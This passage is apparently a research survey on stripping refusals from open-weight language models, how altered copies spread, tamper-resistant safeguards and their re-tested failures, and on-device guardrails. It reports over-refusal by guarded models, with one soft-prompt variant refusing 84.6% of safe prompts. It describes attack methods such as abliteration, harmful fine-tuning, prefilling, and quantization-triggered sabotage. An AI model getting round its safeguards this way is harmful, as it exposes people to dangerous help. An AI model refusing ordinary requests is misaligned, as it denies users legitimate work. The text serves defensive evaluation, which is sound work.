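Each model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The worst result for each model was above 0.74, and the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less.

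The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as among the most popular. That is a little generous, since none had more than 8 billion parameters and five were versions of the same Llama model that researchers had hardened against attack. But larger models don't seem to be much better protected. In a smaller test, the team fine-tuned Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B on 64 harmful examples. The models scored 0.86 and 0.93, each higher than the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family under the same type of attack.

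The study measured how much each safeguard weakened, which only indirectly indicates how long it would delay an attacker. Of the five hardened models, TAR resisted tampering best, with a worst score 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's. But it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. Another hardened model, CRL, kept its abilities and withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the ordinary model, but did no better against deliberate attacks.

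The 10% limit makes the results more realistic, but it also means that the successful attacks, by design, did little damage to the model's abilities. When the team removed the limit and looked only for the most harmful-looking replies, one attack lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, leaving a model that will answer anything but is much less likely to be right.

### What removal costs

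People who distribute altered models often say that removing refusals does not make a model worse at other tasks, and some standard tests support them. Arditi and colleagues tested the largest model in each of five families before and after removal. Scores on three tests of knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects a model learns to refuse.

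Scores fall further on harder tests. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), four models that reason at length before answering typically lost 5% to 30% of their original scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests. Slight damage may not stop a model from recalling a fact, but one mistake in a long chain of reasoning can make the answer wrong.

Dombrowski and colleagues also asked their Llama-3 models 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model rate the answers. Fine-tuning usually lowered the ratings by 10 to 30 percentage points, less for larger models, while removing the refusal direction made little difference. This loss had not shown up in the multiple-choice tests.

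A skilled developer can remove refusals while avoiding much of the damage to a model's capabilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, removed the refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b before its release. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests, and its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA held up. The researchers had OpenAI's training systems and expertise, which most people altering models at home lack.

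Tampering with a model's weights can also reduce its accuracy less than a jailbreak does. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions, then tried to get the models to answer them again. Fine-tuning the refusals away largely preserved accuracy, while the PAIR jailbreak reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. However, these refusals were recent additions on narrow topics, and may have been easier to remove without losing accuracy than the refusals a developer builds in.

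Removing refusals can also shift a model's predictions without a visible loss of ability. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had original and altered versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model predict whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall over 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task, yet the altered Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the altered Qwen 7.4 points more often. The altered Gemma became slightly less confident and the altered Qwen more confident. Both altered models still followed instructions well, and none of the versions had any real skill at picking shares.

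This is one independent researcher's study of two models that the same person had altered, so it can't show how common such changes are. But it suggests that a company using an altered model as an agent should retest the model's judgement, even on tasks the original never refused.

Removal is also often incomplete. Arditi and colleagues' altered version of Llama 2 70B complied with only 4.4% of harmful requests with Meta's standard system prompt, compared with 62.9% without it. Whoever runs the model can delete the prompt, but the result shows that the model retained some ability to refuse. An earlier survey, cited in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found that altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average.

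It is unclear whether newer models are harder to alter. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared recent models with their predecessors and found clear differences in four of ten comparisons. The newer model kept more of its refusals in three of those four and fewer in the other.

### Willing but not necessarily able

Removing refusals makes a model willing to help, but it doesn't give it knowledge it never had. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, the released model scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues trained it to stop refusing and to be better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline. They attribute the gains from this training partly to the end of the refusals and partly to greater ability. Even after the same training, the model remained well below the experts on questions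 about finding errors in laboratory protocols.

They added the biology training, and similar training in hacking, to imitate an attacker with strong technical skills and a budget of millions of dollars. The resulting models generally did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. A model reaches that threshold in biology when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the altered model had not reached "High", according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

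OpenAI was judging its own product, but it tested the model in the state an attacker would want, which few developers had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of worst-case assessments of open-weight models. The reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss-120b, which was more than a year old by December 2026, and a stronger model might cross the threshold once someone removed its refusals.

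The distinction also affects how to interpret compliance rates. An altered model with a few billion parameters may answer every question about a weapon but get much of the information wrong. The same compliance rate is more worrying in a model that can check its own work, use tools and correct its mistakes.

### How altered copies spread

Most people who use an altered model did not alter it themselves. The change is in the file, so anyone who downloads the file gets it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 altered models on one public site, with an average of 15,461 downloads each. If altering one of them took a skilled person 40 hours, that would be about nine seconds of work per download. There are probably far fewer users than downloads, because people and automated systems can download the same file repeatedly, but the work per user would still be tiny.

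Some accounts altered the models, and largely separate accounts compressed them to run on ordinary computers. 10a Labs counted 3,471 original altered models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and only 24% of them also published compressed copies. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the files and nobody checked its work by hand.

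Taking down an original therefore does little, because other accounts have already copied it in several formats, sometimes on other sites. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three largest redistributors, which had published 936 copies, disappeared from the site, but further copies of those files remained available elsewhere. Acting against the biggest redistributors would still affect more files than acting against the same number of original publishers. It could also remove a lot of harmless material, since altered models made up only 6% of what another of the three published.

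Altering a model has also become easier. It used to require some understanding of how the network works, but in late 2025 a developer released a tool that automated the process, so people who alter models can now rely on someone else's skill, as people who download them already did. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338, and the number of people publishing them rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

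Ease of installation seems to matter more than the supply of altered models. 10a Labs also looked for publicly shared software built on altered models and found 1,643 applications. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth picked up before the new tool appeared, around the time altered models became easier to install. General chatbots made up 37% of the applications. The classifier labelled 25% explicitly malicious, meaning they were for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, though an application's stated purpose isn't evidence that anyone has used it to cause harm.

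## Attempts to build safeguards that survive tampering, 2024 to 2026

An ideal safeguard for an open-weight model would make restoring a harmful ability about as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it, while leaving harmless uses intact. Making it even harder would achieve little, because the attacker could start from another model. Ordinary refusals fall far short because the ability stays in the weights, and the attacker only has to stop the model from refusing.

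Tamper resistance is hard to achieve because the model must remain useful for harmless tasks. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless.

A claim of tamper resistance means little unless it specifies a limit on the attacker. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares such claims to the ratings of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. For models, researchers usually state the limit in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the attacker shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. Batch sizes vary, so 1,000 steps with 64 examples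 each use four times as many examples as 1,000 steps with 16.

Testing a model only at the end of an attack could miss a point at which it was both harmful and capable, because further training might then have degraded it. An attacker could stop at that point. *TamperTest*, a framework presented at the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, therefore measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning and summarises the results in a "tamper resistance integral".

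### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. It starts with a model whose dangerous knowledge the developer has already suppressed, for instance by scrambling the model's internal response to text about bioweapons. A little fine-tuning would normally restore that knowledge. To make this harder, TAR simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on dangerous text for 64 steps. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. It does this 750 times, using several simulated attacks.

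The method has two levels because the attacker's training runs inside the defender's. The defender looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attack, and E averages over the simulated attacks. L_TR is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge, and L_retain is low if the unattacked model handles harmless text as it did before. λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms.

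Calculating exactly how each change to the original weights would affect the result of 64 further steps may not be feasible, so TAR approximates the effect by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates which adjustment would help after the shift and applies that adjustment to the original weights.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss, L_TR, was crucial. Earlier work had tried to maximise the attacker's error, but the error jumped only for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. TAR instead trains the model so that, when attacked, its next-token predictions on dangerous text are as uncertain as possible. As training progressed, the predictions came to stay uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

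Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, each lasting 500 steps by default. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but are not hazardous themselves.

| | Biosecurity | Chemical security | Cybersecurity |
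|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR, before attacks | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, average after attacks | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Best other method, average after attacks | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
| General knowledge, undefended | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

TAR did much better than the other methods, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points. Averaging over attacks can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one attack that works. For example, 22 attacks that left the biosecurity score at 28% and four that restored it completely would average about 35%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less reliable against some kinds of attack, including fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of added weights.

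TAR did less to protect refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Models that break when retrained

A self-destructing model works normally until somebody retrains it for harmful purposes, and then it loses its general ability. Henderson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed a version for large language models called SEAM.

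SEAM relies on gradients. A gradient is a direction in which changing the weights would increase the model's error on some examples, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_a be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. If an attacker takes a small training step of size η on harmful examples, the error on harmless examples changes by approximately

−η (g_a · g_b)

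If the gradients for harmful and harmless examples point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and a training step towards harmful answers also reduces the error on harmless examples. SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. The dot product is then negative, so each step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

The full training objective is L_ul + αL_up + βL_sd. L_sd measures how closely the two gradients align, and reducing it makes an attacker's training steps damage the model. L_ul makes the model less likely to give harmful answers to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps, which do more damage. L_up teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and keeps it stable. Without it, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing before any attack.

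Wang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, mainly a small Llama 2. The side effects were minor. The Llama model's average score on four general tests fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and it still learned harmless tasks about as well as the original. It also refused fewer safe requests, 16% instead of 24%.

The standard attack used 1,000 harmful examples over 250 steps. Gentle versions left the SEAM model mostly harmless, while the most aggressive version reduced its general score to below 30%, close to guessing on some tests. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and none of their main attacks achieved this. But when they trained SEAM on half the harm categories and attacked it with the rest, the gentlest attack produced a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%, which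 narrowly meets their definition.

A determined attacker could mount a larger attack than that, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attack designed to preserve the model's general ability could avoid the collapse. The collapse also ruins only the attacker's copy, so the attacker can go back to the original file and try again.

### How re-tests changed the results

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representation of harmful requests into noise. The RepNoise paper had reported that a model trained this way still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

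The original RepNoise test presented the attacker's examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of the attack configurations, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. They repeated three of the attacks on TAR in the same way. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, which matters because someone running the model at home can keep repeating an attack that usually fails.

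TAR resisted attacks partly because the first steps of an attack changed the weights so sharply that the model's performance broke down. Once Qi and colleagues avoided this instability, their attack succeeded consistently. They also recovered much of the biosecurity score by fine-tuning on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, which suggests that TAR had mostly hidden the knowledge.

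The way testers ask questions can lead them to underestimate a model's knowledge. The first public TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions when testers looked only at which answer letter it rated most likely. It scored above 45% when they used its usual chat format and read its full answers. A second version fixed this, but often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. It also complied more often with harmful requests on other subjects, 18.8% of the time on one test instead of 4.3%.

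Qi and colleagues quote TAR's developers as claiming resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the revised TAR paper claims resistance to only hundreds. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed only several hundred at best.

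Hossain and colleagues tested seven published defences on each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One of the seven, SDD, is meant to degrade a model's answers when someone fine-tunes it for harm, much as SEAM is. For two of the models, the SDD version's average harmfulness score after deliberate attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended version's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

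Some defences did help against weak attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited one attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. A tuned version of the Booster defence cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that fine-tunes a model on customer messages without noticing that a few are harmful, but it would do little against someone who wants to remove the safeguards.

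### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM start with a model that has already learned what its developer wants to suppress. The alternative is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

A language model drew up a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats, and a program searched the training data for them. About 92% of the training documents passed because they contained fewer than two of the terms. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A milder version sent some of them to a small classifier that could tell an ordinary biology article from a worrying one. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

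O'Brien and colleagues first had to correct the WMDP biology test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also tested their models on a version that didn't show the possible answers side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on that version, and about as well as an unfiltered model on tests outside biology.

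The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on biological-threat text for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The models still showed substantial resistance, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid Circuit Breakers, one such safeguard, but did not restore the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

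This comes much closer to the goal of making it as expensive to restore a capability as to teach it, because the attacker has to teach the model the subject. But the computing cost is still low. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates the cost at about $200. Even an attack ten times as long would cost only around $2,000, and other people could then download the result.

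An attacker may find good training material harder to get than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues had a ready-made collection of relevant documents, and the WMDP datasets and tests had cost more than $200,000 to build. Material that explains how to make a weapon should be harder to collect than these fairly harmless substitutes, and it is unknown how much of it an attacker would need. The effect of model size is also unknown, since a larger model takes more computation per fine-tuning step but might need fewer steps.

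The filter was also unusually well matched to the test, because its word list came from the same collection of documents as the attacker's training text. The models were weak, because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the standard biology questions. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the general science it was still trained on.

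Researchers also tried teaching a model false information about biological threats, hoping to make the real facts harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit over data filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on tests of the subject, perhaps because even false biology text helped them guess.

### Facts and behaviour

Safety pretraining aims to make a model generally safer during its main training stage, for example by filtering out toxic and other harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained this way. The filtered models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could still get past the filtered models' safeguards.

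O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what the filter removes. A fact about a particular virus is precise and appears in relatively few documents, so a model that hasn't read them probably won't know it. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from ordinary text. It may even need to see some bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

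The amount of data removed probably matters as well. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI filtered hazardous text from the training data of gpt-oss-120b and cut several biology datasets by about half. After gpt-oss-120b and o4-mini were trained further to stop them refusing, they did about equally well on biology tests, even though OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way. Half of a large biology collection may still cover most of the same facts.

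### When the user supplies the knowledge

Filtering the training data can't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt. A model trained without text about a pathogen can still interpret a paper about it that the user supplies, because filtering removes the facts but leaves reading comprehension and general knowledge of biology. Training a model not to understand new scientific text would make it useless to scientists.

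O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models with 1,000 questions based on research abstracts. The models did well when they could see the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped them from using the abstract. But none of the models withstood an attack that both fine-tuned them and showed them the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage with a search tool can also read it, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring when the answer is not in one paper and the model can find dozens, combine them and correct the user's mistakes.

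The same weakness can be an advantage on a hosted service, where the provider could filter the model, keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give only vetted researchers access to it. Once the weights are public, anyone can connect the model to their own database.

### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

A developer can remove much of the information about dangerous pathogens from a model and still have a good writing assistant or programming tool. Cybersecurity is harder to separate from useful work. Fixing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require understanding how the code works, finding where it goes wrong and testing what happens. Filtering hacking guides out of the training data would remove some specialised knowledge, but filtering out everything that teaches these skills would remove most programming material.

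Wallace and colleagues' experiments with gpt-oss-120b fit this view, although they didn't test filtering. They trained the model on 264 hacking challenges, but any improvement on the professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. Developers want to fix these problems for ordinary programming, and fixing them would probably also make a model better at hacking.

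TAR's good results in cybersecurity don't contradict this, because they came from multiple-choice questions. A model can fail a test of facts about hacking and still be good at finding errors in code.

### Attacks that need no retraining

Many of these defences assume that an attacker has to fine-tune the model, which may be unnecessary if the model already contains the dangerous knowledge. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) re-tested TAR and SEAM using well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three sets of harmful requests.

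*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, found the same weakness in a wider range of models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B, which was pretrained for safety, and a small Llama 3.2 model with a self-destructing safeguard. One attack set the system prompt and the start of the model's reply, which anyone running a model can do. Another suppressed refusals by altering the model's internal activity. Both leave the weights unchanged, so no retraining occurs to trigger a self-destructing safeguard. Harmful responses increased substantially, and the study concludes that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete definition of tamper resistance.

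A model that lacks the knowledge should resist attacks better, because even if an attack makes it more compliant, it can't supply facts it never learned. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering the training data protected against most attacks that altered the prompt or the model's internal activity, though one internal attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. SafeLM's poor result doesn't count against this, because its training targeted harmful behaviour in general.

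### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards surviving tampering can test how dangerous the model would be without them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to designing a building for several times its expected load.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI tested an altered version of the model, which stayed below OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. OpenAI also checked whether the release would significantly advance open models' biology capabilities. Another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests.

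Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology by training it to use a web browser better and to spot errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. In tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the result was on average about as capable as OpenAI's hosted o3 model, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. For cybersecurity, they had it attack simulated computer networks, but neither it nor o3 succeeded without hints.

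Comparing a new model only with existing ones can hide a gradual rise in danger. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, no single release looks like a big change, but after ten releases the score is 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise developers to also consider the absolute level of danger.

Such a test can also underestimate what attackers will achieve. OpenAI's team had excellent training systems but limited data on specialised attacks, and used fairly simple software around the model. A developer cannot withdraw weights once they are released, so an attacker can combine them with better tools a year later.

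In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models were comprehensively testing what their models could do without safeguards. They noted that Meta generally did not publish figures on the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

In November 2026, Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It recommends that open-weight developers respond to warning signs at lower levels of dangerous capability than hosted providers do, because they can't add monitoring or restrict access after releasing the weights. This requires a good estimate of what an attacker could achieve, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is still unclear how to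 make one rigorously.

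## Guardrails that run on the device itself, 2024 to 2026

To fit a model on a phone, developers store its weights with fewer bits or cut out parts of the network. Either change can remove some of the model's refusals before anyone attacks it, and developers can miss this if they check only that the model still answers questions well. A guardrail on the device can make up for some of the lost refusals, but it has to run with little memory, on a battery, and on hardware its developer doesn't control.

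### Refusals lost in compression

In *LiteLMGuard* (2025), Nakka, Dani and colleagues tested seven quantized open-weight models with 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters on Android phones. They sent each model two sets of plainly worded harmful requests, one of 50 and one of 120. Three of the models, Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5, answered more than 80% of the requests without any jailbreak.

That figure is probably too high, because the automated judge counted every reply without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe. The researchers also didn't test the same models before compression, so nobody can tell from these results how many of the missing refusals were due to compression. Earlier work on Llama 2 and Vicuna, which Nakka and colleagues summarise, is better evidence that compression makes models less safe. Those models became less resistant to attacks as the number of bits per weight fell,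 and the compressed versions produced more toxic text.

Removing parts of a model can have the same effect. A model processes text in a series of layers, and skipping some saves memory and time. *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025) describes experiments at the University of California, Riverside, on LLaVA 1.5, which takes images and text. Some of the skipped layers were essential for refusing. Given a harmless picture and a malicious question, the trimmed model in one case explained in detail how to build a bomb.

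The Riverside team retrained the model so that its refusals no longer depended on layers that a developer might remove. The university says the retrained model reliably refused dangerous questions with only a fraction of its layers, but its announcement gives no success rates. The retraining protects against accidental damage when a developer shrinks the model, but someone can still fine-tune it to comply with dangerous requests.

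Refusals may be easy to damage by accident because they depend on so little of the network. In *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?*, Karamat and Chamon (2026) found that refusals in a small Llama 2 model depend heavily on less than 0.2% of its weights. General knowledge is probably spread more widely, so it may survive rounding errors that weaken refusals.

Compression can also hide deliberate sabotage. Nakka and colleagues cite research showing that someone can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once it is quantized. A safety test of the full-precision version would find nothing wrong, so developers need to test the compressed copy that people will use. That is difficult for open-weight models, because someone other than the developer often compresses them.

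### Checking the prompt

LiteLMGuard, built by Nakka and colleagues, is a small classifier that screens the user's prompt before it reaches the main model. If it classifies the prompt as one a model should answer, the app passes the prompt on. Otherwise the app shows a refusal and the main model never runs. The classifier doesn't use the main model's weights or activations, so it works with any model, including one that no longer reliably refuses harmful prompts.

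The researchers first tried keyword rules, which didn't generalize. They then had GPT-4o write 2,440 training prompts in 61 categories of harm, with 20 prompts to answer and 20 to refuse in each category. Because both kinds cover the same subjects, a classifier can't do well by blocking every mention of a subject such as drugs. They trained seven small networks on this data, and the most accurate was a version of ELECTRA with 15 million parameters.

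LiteLMGuard blocked about 94% of the harmful prompts in its developers' tests, which included two published jailbreaks as well as plain requests. Google's ShieldGemma did about four percentage points better, but it is more than a hundred times as large. On three phones, LiteLMGuard added an average delay of about 135 milliseconds, although a few prompts took up to 480 milliseconds on a Pixel 8.

The paper calls the 94% "filtering accuracy", but both test sets contained only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The evidence on harmless prompts comes from a held-out part of the GPT-4o data, where the classifier misclassified 1.6% of one kind of prompt and 2.9% of the other. Real questions vary more than those written by a single model, so false alarms could be more common in use.

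A filter that checks only the prompt also can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. Anthropic addresses this with a classifier that checks the request and reply together, but on a phone this would mean processing more text for each answer.

### Working inside the model

A conventional guard model checks the main model's full reply after it is written, which can nearly double the memory and computation needed. In June 2026, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at Qualcomm, which makes phone chips, published *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*. They tried to get the benefit of a guard model without running one on the phone.

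A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a set of similar lists that don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts these lists directly, and the phone places them before the user's text. Qualcomm's version has 100 lists and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

To train the soft prompt, the researchers gave the model 10,000 prompts. For each prompt x, the model wrote a reply, and a guard model estimated the probability that the reply was safe. If this was 90%, most of the training signal encouraged the model to give the same reply again, and a small part encouraged it to refuse. The aim is to make the model with the soft prompt behave like the original model with a guard model attached. The researchers measure the difference with the total variation distance:

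D = ½ Σ | p(r | x) − q(r | x, W) |

Here p is the probability that the guarded system gives the reply r, q is the probability that the model with soft prompt W gives it, and the sum covers all possible replies. For any prompt, the two systems' chances of replying safely can't differ by more than D. If D is 0.05, they differ by at most five percentage points. However, training doesn't ensure that D will be small for new kinds of prompt, and it also copies the guard model's mistakes into the soft prompt.

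The soft prompt requires much less computation and memory than a guard model. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the soft prompt increased the computation per token by 9%, compared with 39% for a guard model. The soft prompt increased memory use by less than 1%, while a guard model with a billion parameters increased it by 30% to 100% across the models tested.

The soft prompt protects less well than a guard model. Under a "Do Anything Now" jailbreak, it raised the share of safe replies from 37% to 77%, leaving nearly a quarter unsafe. The measured improvement also depends on which model grades the replies. Llama Guard models both trained the soft prompt and graded most of the results. They rated an unprotected Llama model with 1 billion parameters safe on 71% of the HarmBench requests. IBM's Granite Guardian rated the same model safe on 92.25%, which left much less to improve,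 and the soft prompt raised that to 98.25%.

Refusals of harmless requests rose too. On 2,000 prompts labelled safe, the unprotected 3-billion-parameter model refused 27.3%, suggesting that many of the prompts were borderline. The soft prompt raised this to 36.1%, about the same as adding a guard model. With a soft prompt trained using a different measure of distance, the model did about as well on safety but refused 84.6% of the safe prompts, a problem that testing only harmful requests would miss.

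*GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, March 2026) reads the model's activations without changing its behaviour. After the main model processes the prompt, but before it generates any output, a classifier uses the last token's activations at one layer to decide whether the prompt looks malicious. If it does, the system refuses. Otherwise, the model continues from the computation it has already done, so little computation is wasted.

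The classifier compares the new activations u with stored examples v from its training, using

K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

This similarity is 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The stored examples that matter most lie near the boundary between harmless and malicious prompts, and the classifier assigns the new prompt to the side it resembles more.

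Mia and colleagues trained the classifier on 94,320 prompts, 52,000 of them harmless. With the classifier protecting a small Llama 2 model, eight of nine kinds of jailbreak never succeeded, and the ninth succeeded 0.74% of the time. But all nine kinds were in the training data, so these results are weak evidence of how the defence would handle a kind it wasn't trained on.

The layer-by-layer results add to that doubt. At the first layer, before the model has done much processing, the classifier caught every prompt from most of the nine kinds of jailbreak but only about half of the plainly worded harmful requests. It was probably detecting the style of familiar jailbreaks more than the harm in them. In later layers, it caught as many as 99.5% of the plain requests with Llama 2, but at most 93.5% with Vicuna. Plain requests matter most for a compressed model that has stopped refusing them.

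The researchers also argue that small models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than large ones. They compared two sizes each of Llama 2, Qwen and Vicuna. The smaller Llama 2 and Qwen models were more vulnerable, but attacks succeeded more often on the larger Vicuna (63.9% on average) than on the smaller one (55.3%).

### Several checks in a row

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, combine existing tools into a sequence of four stages, in a system published in October:

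1. An input check compares the request with lists of harmless and harmful patterns and runs a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks. A match with the harmless list lets the request straight through, which reduces false alarms but means the other checks never see it.
2. The system sorts the request by intent, so that a message suggesting a risk of self-harm, for example, gets special handling.
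3. It looks for relevant documents and gives them to the model if they match the request well enough.
4. An output check screens the reply for harmful content. It also has the model write several versions, since large differences between them suggest guesswork, and compares the reply with any documents from the third stage.

The system records each decision and the reason for it, which makes it easier to find out later which stage failed.

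Zhou and colleagues tested SAFESHIELD with Qwen3 4B on 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. The model alone blocked 69% of the harmful prompts and 1.5% of the harmless ones. With SAFESHIELD, those figures rose to 88% and 10.5%. In a separate test on HarmBench, the unprotected model gave unsafe answers to 15.75% of harmful requests, and the full system did so for 0.25%. Most of that reduction came from the input check, and removing the output check left the rate at 0.25%.

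The output check may matter more when a harmless-looking request produces a harmful reply, but the system was less reliable on harmful output. On the researchers' own set of 600 difficult cases, it handled 83% correctly overall but only 70% of those about harmful output.

### The cost on a real device

The HarmBench requests took an average of 297 milliseconds, mainly because the input check stopped most of them before the model wrote anything. Harmless requests take longer because they go through the remaining stages. In one example from the system's log, a question about the capital of France took 917 milliseconds. Writing several versions of an answer to compare them also uses battery power, but the paper doesn't measure how much.

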